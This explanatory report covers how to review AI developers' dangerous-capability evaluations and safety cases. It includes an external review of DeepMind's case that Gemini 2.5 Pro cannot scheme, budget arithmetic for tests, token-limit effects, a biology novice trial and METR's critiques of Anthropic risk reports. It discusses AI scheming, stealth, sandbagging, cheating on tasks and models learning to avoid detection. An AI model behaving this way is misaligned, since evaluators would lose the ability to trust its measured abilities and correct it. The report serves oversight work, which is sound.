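Developers don't always release the exact model version that they or outside evaluators tested. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots unless stated otherwise, but outside evaluators tested various earlier or altered versions. A reviewer who relies on an outside evaluator's result should check which version produced it. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. Changing the safeguards could alter the refusal rates SecureBio measured but should not alter the model's underlying ability.

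Some products run an existing model with more computing power. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 Pro mainly from the ordinary GPT-5.5's results. OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately only where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk. A reviewer could challenge a decision not to test it separately by pointing to a related benchmark on which the Pro setting does much better.

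METR made the scope of its findings easier to check when it extended its results on GPT-5 to a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the later model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also said that important differences in the model's architecture, its training incentives, or what it could do with its surroundings would have mattered. Anyone who knew of such a difference could have raised a specific challenge.

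Evaluation results also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores were steady between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. These scores measure safeguards rather than ability, so they matter when a developer concedes that a model is dangerous and relies on refusals it measured at launch.

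A judgement the developer borrowed from an earlier assessment can also become outdated. In July 2026, Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. By September, incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain, and it rated its newest model's alignment risk low instead of very low. Anyone relying on the July comparison should check whether Anthropic would still give Fable 5 the same rating.

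### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), a team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed a whole safety case. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. They worked from material Google DeepMind had published. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

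The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It then argued from proxy tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

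The reviewers worked in this order:

1. They studied safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 method.
2. Each reviewer read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They checked its scope, its purpose, the decision it was meant to support, and its logic.
4. They drew up a model of the system, including the tools, memory and monitoring around the language model.
5. They brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them.
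6. In parallel, they weighed the test results, checked the literature that DeepMind cited and looked for counter-examples.
7. They developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

Reading the case alone first helped the reviewers avoid groupthink and turned up many of the doubts they later developed in detail. They think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing material before doing more work.

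They dispute the premise in DeepMind's threat model that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Their counter-examples involved no great skill at stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a mistaken software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

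CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses were less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers used their own definition, which also included 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were accidents, so neither would directly refute DeepMind's claim if it were narrowed to deliberate, covert harm, but both would still be reasons to ask how much harm ordinary oversight prevents.

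The reviewers also found that some tasks were too similar to count as separate tests. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests followed one pattern, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it.

They weighed the results by how well each discriminated between the claim and its opposite. They graded the support in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they considered numerical probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related. They reached the same grades for both abilities:

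| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in the form that matters in deployment | Weak |

The deployment claims have weaker support, largely because the tests cover few situations and mostly examine the model without the tools, memory and other software it would be used with. The grades also deserve some caution, because the two reviewers who assigned them valued the exercise as a way of examining the evidence but found its outputs "not directly useful".

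The three counter-cases concern more than individual tests. The first is that DeepMind's evaluations can't adequately establish the absence of the two abilities. The second is that DeepMind relies on human oversight without describing it in enough detail or showing that it works. The third is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls changes to the model and who can stop a deployment.

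### Which objections DeepMind could answer

DeepMind could answer some of the objections in a sentence or two. The reviewers asked what counts as severe harm, and whether "internal deployment" means use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also pointed out that the main claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covers only harm through scheming. DeepMind could define its terms and either narrow the claim or defend it as written.

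Other objections are still specific, but answering them would take new work. DeepMind could answer the objection about the 11 tests by adding different tests, by showing that the nine are less alike than they look, or by claiming less about what the tests show. It could also test the model with the tools and memory that employees would use, as the reviewers suggest. The reviewers number their defeaters and attach each to a particular claim, often with a proposed remedy, so DeepMind could reply to them one by one.

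DeepMind could partly answer the sandbagging objection. The reviewers list the "absence of a proof" that the model didn't sandbag among the gaps, and DeepMind can't supply such a proof. But it could address their other complaints, which are that it gave no argument against sandbagging, used no technique to reduce it, and didn't work out how sandbagging would affect the conclusion.

The broadest objection is that testing a model only from the outside can never give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. This may well be true, but it applies to every frontier model, so it belongs in a debate about what evidence regulators should require. The demand for evidence about DeepMind's safety culture is similar, although DeepMind could at least describe who has the authority to stop a deployment.

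How much DeepMind has to answer also depends on the safety case's purpose. The reviewers held it to the standard of a deployment decision, though they admitted they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. DeepMind had cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the reviewers some reason to treat it as more than research. If it was only research, the gaps would limit what DeepMind could conclude from it, but they wouldn't show that a release decision was unsupported.

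DeepMind doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the review. In August 2025, British lawmakers had made a more general complaint about the same model, criticising a "minimal" model card that lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company stood by its testing and reporting. The same reply would not address the review's point that nine of the 11 tests follow one pattern.

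## Spending a limited evaluation budget

DeepMind would have needed new tests to answer some of its reviewers' objections. A developer rarely has time for every test a reviewer could reasonably request. With two weeks left before a release, testing one gap usually means leaving another untested, so a reviewer should be able to say why a particular gap should be tested ahead of others. The case for a test depends on how likely it is to find a dangerous capability if there is one, and on how useful that finding would be.

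### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds in a share p of independent attempts at a task, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an evaluator has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60.

Reviewers often need to work out the highest success rate that could plausibly have produced a run of failures. Suppose the model fails 30 times out of 30. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would do that about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the upper limit on the true rate is about 9.5% at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 10% here.

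A 9.5% limit on the success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can retry quickly and easily tell which attempts worked. A program that tries to break into a server might make a hundred attempts overnight and automatically detect any success. Someone following a bad laboratory protocol could lose weeks on each failure without learning what went wrong. For the server attack, a developer might want to lower the limit to 1%, which takes about 300 test attempts without a success.

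All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if they share a fault. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the testing software makes success impossible, for example by truncating output. Sixty attempts by a model that otherwise succeeds 5% of the time would then reveal the ability 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.95), and 600 attempts would reveal it 60% of the time. The extra 540 attempts add only three percentage points because they don't fix the software.

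Splitting the original 60 attempts between two different set-ups would be better. If each set-up independently has a 40% chance of a disabling fault, 30 attempts with each reveal the ability about 72% of the time. Real set-ups are less independent, since the same engineers may build both and repeat a mistake. But a reviewer who suspects weak elicitation should still ask for different tools, prompts or testers before asking for more attempts.

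### What a test is worth

A test is worth running if it could change what the developer does and the change matters enough. As a formula, its value is

(chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided) − cost of the test − cost of delay

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a gap in the evaluation hides the fact that the model is above the capability threshold. A new test would detect this 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The developer will release the model with light safeguards unless the test finds something, so the test has a 6% chance (0.10 × 0.60) of changing the decision. If stronger safeguards would then avoid a loss of $50 million, the test is worth $3 million before costs. Subtracting $400,000 for the test and $1 million for the delay leaves a net value of $1.6 million.

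The test will most likely find nothing. After a clean result, the chance of a crossing is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

The clean result cuts the estimated risk by more than half, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence that the model is below the threshold.

False alarms make a test less valuable. If this test also flagged 5% of the models below the threshold, the developer would have a 4.5% chance of imposing needless safeguards, and only 57% of positive results would be real crossings. The developer would probably want a second test before acting on a positive result.

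A good test can also be useless if the decision it would inform is already settled. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology, so another test of whether it is High would be unlikely to change the safeguards, though a test of whether it is Critical might.

### Three challenges and one budget

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model is below one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. It has $600,000 left for tests, and a reviewer has raised three challenges:

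- *Truncated output.* The software for the cyber tests cut off information that the model needed. There is a 30% chance that this hides a crossing, and a rerun would catch 90% of crossings.
- *Short runs.* The developer stopped each cyber attempt after 2 million tokens. There is a 10% chance that this hides a crossing, and a rerun with 50 million tokens would catch 60%.
- *No beginners.* The biology test consisted of expert questions, and the developer never checked whether beginners do better with the model's help. There is a 2% chance that this hides a crossing, and a small study would catch half.

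| Challenge | Chance of changing the decision | Loss avoided | Cost of test | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | 27% | $10 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | $2.6 million |
| Short runs | 6% | $10 million | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0.4 million |
| No beginners | 1% | $50 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | −$0.5 million |

On these figures, the developer should fix the truncated output first. If the rerun puts the model above the cyber threshold, the developer can skip the longer runs, because it will have to strengthen its safeguards anyway. It could also save money by making both changes in one rerun. The study with beginners isn't worth its cost, even though the developer could afford it.

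Now suppose a biosecurity expert objects that the $50 million expected loss is based on a small local attack, and that allowing for an epidemic raises it to $2 billion. The study's value rises to $19 million (1% of $2 billion, less $1 million), which moves it from last place to first. After funding the study, the developer can still afford to fix the truncated output, but not to do separate longer runs.

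However, this ranking assumes that without the study, the developer would release the model with light safeguards. Suppose stronger biological safeguards would cost $5 million. A 2% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $40 million, so the developer should add the safeguards immediately. The study couldn't justify leaving them off, because a clean result would still leave about a 1% chance of a crossing and an expected loss of $20 million. When the possible loss is very large and the precaution is fairly cheap, paying for the precaution can make more sense than paying for the test.

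Very large losses also make the formula hard to use. If the loss is $1 trillion, a test with a one-in-a-million chance of changing the decision is worth $1 million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance by intuition. The problem is smaller when all the tests concern the same catastrophe. The loss then multiplies the value of every test equally, so the reviewer can rank the tests by how much each dollar adds to the chance of changing the decision.

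People may also disagree about the prior, the chance before testing that a gap hides a crossing. Suppose the reviewer puts it at 30% for the short runs and the developer puts it at 2%. The rerun is then worth $1.6 million by the reviewer's estimate and -$80,000 by the developer's. They only have to decide whether the prior is above 3.3%, the point at which the rerun pays for itself ($200,000 divided by 60% of $10 million), and they can often find cheap evidence about that.

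For example, the developer can count how many failed attempts ran out of tokens. A low count would be more informative than a high one, since raising the limit can't do much for attempts that ended before reaching it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but simulating a range of limits showed almost no gain from extra tokens, apparently because the model was using them unproductively.

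Poor prior estimates also limit how much any ranking can help. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) examines how to divide computing power among problems of unknown difficulty. Giving more to the problems where it should help most works if there is a well-calibrated record of past success. Without one, no rule is likely to beat an even split by much. The same caution seems sensible in safety testing, though the paper isn't about that. If nobody has a track record of guessing which gaps matter, a developer with three similarly priced tests might do better to run a small version of each than to spend the whole budget on the one it finds most plausible.

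### How long testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and an unnamed source quoted by Windows Central said they found dangerous capabilities two months in. A one-week test would have ended long before then, though testers who knew they had only a week might have worked in a different order.

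Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools and find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Longer windows cause delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release something quite different from what the evaluators tested.

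More recent testing windows seem longer. SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly four times as long as it had before an earlier OpenAI release. OpenAI also described the testing of GPT-5.6 as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", although that could mean that many people worked in parallel rather than that the period was longer.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published rough durations for its three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The second tier adds custom elicitation and some expert work, and takes one to two weeks. The most thorough tier can take several weeks. A developer that offers one week therefore largely limits testing to the automated tier, which AISI says gives low confidence that the tests have brought out a model's full ability.

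### What more computing buys

Some gaps are easy to test because the developer only has to let the model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly AISI researchers, measured the effect of doing this. They gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

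| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

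The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Still, the table helps a reviewer decide where to object to a small token limit. The objection is somewhat justified for mathematics and expert knowledge. It is weaker for SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit is already generous and raising it made little difference.

Cyber tests are a strong case for larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues used earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and every model was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that on about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks, models succeeded only with more than 10 million tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated attack from AISI, would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit affects the longest tasks first, and these often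 matter most for a capability threshold.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. A limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide more of the new model's ability, and a developer that tests both at the old limit could underestimate the difference between them.

Spending more doesn't always improve results in security work. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rises with the money spent per task, but on BOTS v1, a network-defense benchmark, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. The agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the crucial clue. The study also describes how evaluators can check for this without paying for a new run at every budget. They can take the record of one long run and calculate what the score would have been if they had stopped it earlier.

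The computing may not be very expensive. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an unofficial summary of AISI's work with the security company Irregular, puts the cost of a run at 50 million tokens at about $10 on average and $60 at most. If that is right, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. The figure is secondhand and excludes the cost of staff to build the tasks and read the logs, but it suggests that a large developer would need a good reason to refuse such a rerun because of the cost.

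Work by people costs much more. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, even though it included no new tests of the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that cost or ethics can make it impossible to test a dangerous task end to end.

### What the biology trial left open

The best public example of an expensive test is Active Site's 2025 trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials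 to use.

Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $450,000. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so a developer couldn't have used a study like this to decide on a model release a few weeks away. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to both.

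The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The real rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean raising completion from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

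Suppose someone had thought before the trial that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. A test with 36% power and a 5% rate of false alarms would come out negative 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds and 95% of the time if they did nothing. A negative result would therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. Someone who looked only at whether the result was significant would have learned very little from eight weeks of work.

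Hong and colleagues learned more from the data by combining all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the language models might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. A developer whose threshold was a fivefold increase could cite this as evidence that these models, used in this way, were below it. The result is less useful to a developer whose threshold was a doubling, because the interval extends above two. Another reason for caution is that Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, though they explain why they needed it.

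Recording intermediate steps can reveal an effect that a count of complete successes would miss, and it costs little once the participants are in the laboratory. People with access to AI models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others.

More participants would have narrowed the interval without improving the elicitation. Everyone had the same four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The trial may therefore be weak evidence about what determined people could do after months of learning to use these systems. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. A reviewer would probably learn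 more from a second trial that trained one group much more thoroughly than from a repeat of the first with twice as many people.

### Breadth, depth and unplanned search

A developer with a limited budget can test many dangers lightly or a few thoroughly. AISI's tiers are one compromise, using light tests to decide where to run thorough ones. If the light tests miss 40% of crossings of a danger threshold, the thorough tests can catch at most 60%, however good they are. It seems sensible to test thoroughly a few models that passed the light test, to find out how often the light test misses a crossing.

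Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, have a mathematical model that helps with the choice of tests. They arrange tests along a single scale of danger. If y* is the threshold, y is the AI system's true level and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u, the chance of detecting that the system has crossed the threshold is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

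Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can show that the system has crossed the threshold. Passing easier tests doesn't show this, and the system fails harder ones. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the true level is 6. A developer with excellent tests at levels 3 and 9 but none in between won't detect the crossing, while a developer whose tests have a sensitivity of 1 throughout the range from 5 to 6 has a 63% chance of detecting it.

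Because nobody knows a system's true ability in advance, Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current estimate of that ability and tests for more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, while the second limits how far a system could go beyond the threshold before anyone noticed. Real dangers can't all be placed on one scale, so a developer would have to make this choice separately for biology, cyberattacks and other areas.

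The tokens for a single test can similarly be spent on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total number of tokens among ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where a longer single attempt had barely helped. On FrontierMath the gain was only three points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. A reviewer who suspects that a test under-elicited a model's ability on a hard, many-step task should therefore usually ask for longer runs first. For questions with short answers, repeated attempts are a better use of the same tokens, provided that a real user could tell which answer was right.

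Planned tests only cover what somebody thought of beforehand, so there is a good case for keeping part of the budget for unplanned search. AISI, for example, has experts give a model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far it gets. This work is slow, and AISI says experts usually test each scenario only once. But it can reveal a route to harm that was missing from the threat model, which repeating a benchmark would not do, however many times it was run.

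The argument against unplanned search is that it provides poor evidence for a rule-out claim. Nobody can say what share of dangerous abilities a week of exploration would find, and a team that looks long enough will also find things that seem alarming but aren't. It is better to treat discoveries as leads and check them with a planned test on new tasks. Perhaps a fifth of the budget is reasonable for exploring and following up, though that figure is a guess, and a developer entering an unfamiliar area should probably reserve more.

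### When to stop

A developer can use the value formula to decide when to stop testing. In the $50 million example, a clean result reduced the chance of a crossing from 10% to 4.3%. A second, independent test that also catches 60% of crossings would have a 2.6% chance of changing the decision. That makes it worth about $1.3 million, slightly less than its $1.4 million cost including delay, so the developer can reasonably stop. Repeating the first test would be worth much less because it would have the same flaws.

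The developer should set the number of runs before testing, because a team that can stop at any time may stop at a convenient result. Suppose a model is above the threshold but has a 30% chance of scoring below it on any one run. A developer that runs the test up to three times and reports the first low score will get one 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Reporting every run would expose this. A reviewer can ask how many runs there were and who decided to stop.

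For tests where scores rise with computing power, McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having nearly levelled off when it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling. This rule is useful, but a small test can't measure growth that finely. With five runs on each of 12 problems, one extra success during the last doubling would put the curve well above that threshold. A short flat stretch can also mislead, since a model that gains nothing between 2.5 million and 5 million tokens might still solve something at 50 million. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the developer should report it as a minimum. AISI did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, when it said it expected further improvement beyond its limit of 100 million tokens.

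A safety buffer can justify stopping earlier. DeepMind's paper describes setting a pass condition well below the dangerous level, so that a model that meets the condition should still be some distance from that level. A developer whose model scores 10% against a pass condition of 30% and a threshold of 60% has less reason to pay for perfect elicitation than one whose model scores 29%, unless a specific flaw is large enough to account for the whole gap.

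Sometimes a test stops being informative long before the money runs out. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. More attempts at those tasks would add almost no information, but harder tasks might add a lot. Repeating the same tasks also wouldn't have fixed METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the unresolved question was how to count cheating.

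METR also argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't show whether future models that misbehave less have improved or have just learned to avoid detection. Finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, so a reviewer with this concern should ask for that access before asking for more tests.

Testing often ends because the release date has arrived. A reviewer shouldn't accept a missed deadline as an answer to a challenge, because running out of budget doesn't make it less likely that the model has crossed the capability threshold undetected. If the test was worth running and the developer didn't run it, the developer can postpone the release, add the safeguards it would use for a model above the threshold, or withdraw its claim that the model is below the threshold and say which gap in the testing remains.

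## Writing the challenge and grading how serious it is

The person who decides whether to run a test for a reviewer may know the objection only from a paragraph in a report. From that paragraph, somebody who took no part in the review should be able to work out what is wrong, check it, and see what would follow if the reviewer were right. A usable challenge has seven parts:

1. *The disputed claim*, in the developer's own words.
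2. *The evidence the reviewer considered*, and any important evidence the reviewer asked for but didn't get.
3. *The flaw.*
4. *The direction of the bias*: whether the flaw makes the model look weaker or stronger than it is, or only makes the result less precise.
5. *The effect on the conclusion*, supposing the flaw is real.
6. *The reviewer's confidence*, both that the flaw exists and that it matters.
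7. *What would resolve it*, such as a test, a document or a change of wording, and which answer would make the reviewer drop the objection.

Reviewers can easily forget to state whether a flaw would raise or lower the score, but without this a developer can't tell whether the flaw threatens a rule-out claim. If test questions had leaked into the training data, for instance, the score would probably be too high, and a low score would be even more reassuring than it looked. Reviewers should also separate their confidence that a flaw exists from their confidence that it affected the result. In the invented cyber evaluation, the reviewer could be certain that the software truncated the output and still be unsure whether this prevented even one break-in.

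A short correction doesn't need all seven parts, but an objection that could delay a release probably does.

### What reviewers should disclose about themselves

Readers also need to know who is objecting and what that person was able to see. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of background facts to publish with any AI audit, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. For a reviewer writing a challenge, the most useful are:

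- relevant expertise and track record, which a team can anonymise and pool
- the version of the model the reviewer could use, with or without safeguards, and the time, money and computing power available
- how the developer or anyone else chose the reviewer, and who paid
- whether anyone independent checked the review, and where to send corrections
- what would make the findings out of date, such as further fine-tuning of the model

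Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on how fully they gave such facts, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how auditors were selected and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information about integrity, and it was minimal. The seven by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute scored 0 on integrity.

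These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. An auditor could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had checked the report and explaining why. Practice has also improved, at least at METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) start their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by telling readers that it is "relatively lightweight" and relies solely on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

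Knowing who paid a reviewer doesn't settle whether an objection is correct. If the objection is that a total is wrong, anyone with the figures can check it. Disclosing who paid matters more when readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement, such as when the reviewer grades how serious a flaw is or relies on evidence readers can't see.

### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a good model for a written challenge because METR ties each objection to a particular passage and grades how serious it is. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk that automated research in any field by Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe.

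Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer support this claim because the models scored too well on them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

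METR assessed the main claims along three dimensions:

- *Adequacy of information*: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up?
- *Analytical rigour*: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- *Agreement with the claim*: does METR think there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else?

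Only agreement takes account of evidence from outside the report. METR could therefore criticise Anthropic's reasoning and still agree with its conclusion, as it did for two of these three claims:

| Anthropic's claim (shortened) | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
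| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepts that Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research and that the risk is very low, but it isn't sure that this inability is why the risk is low. Writing only "we disagree with this section" would have hidden that distinction.

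One reason for METR's doubt is that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic could then truthfully say its research wasn't fully automated, yet AI progress could become much faster and bring the dangers that worried Anthropic.

The other reason is that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in several fields. METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A reviewer who believes a claim can still usefully point out that the developer hasn't argued for it.

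### The survey of 16 employees

METR's other objections concern the survey. It graded each objection as *minor* if it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, *significant* if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and *critical* if it was likely to affect the conclusion. METR graded no objection critical. The last column of this table is an interpretation of each flaw, since METR did not always state a direction.

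| Objection | Grade | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "under 50%" | Significant | Very imprecise |
| Employees may be poor judges of what AI can do for their work | Significant | Unknown direction |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no | Significant | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers | Minor | Probably too reassuring |
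| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Probably too reassuring |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Imprecise |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | Slightly too reassuring |

The answer options are the worst problem. An employee who thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher would have chosen "under 50%", and so would one who thought the chance was 45%. If all 16 had thought it was 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. A developer can hardly call a risk very low based on answers compatible with nearly even odds. METR recommends adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

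More respondents wouldn't fix this, since a thousand people choosing "under 50%" would leave the same range. Nor would they correct a misjudgement that respondents share. METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical of people's own estimates. It especially doubts that employees who have spent little time using a model can judge the most it could do with better elicitation. It therefore also asked Anthropic to report what access participants had and for how long.

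METR didn't object to mentioning the survey's purpose, but thought the framing could plausibly lead people to understate what the model could do. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at issue, and told employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

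Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "under 50%". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Those explanations may well be true, but some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, and Anthropic's follow-up would not have found them. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR graded the issue as minor because Anthropic's summaries of the conversations gave no reason to suspect strong pressure, though METR didn't see the conversations.

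One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered. One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall picture, but the safety report made a factual claim about "none of the participants" that the data did not fully support.

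### What seven weeks of review changed

METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it non-public material about the survey and other evidence. It sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood and one that took account of revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR had done the same in March when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

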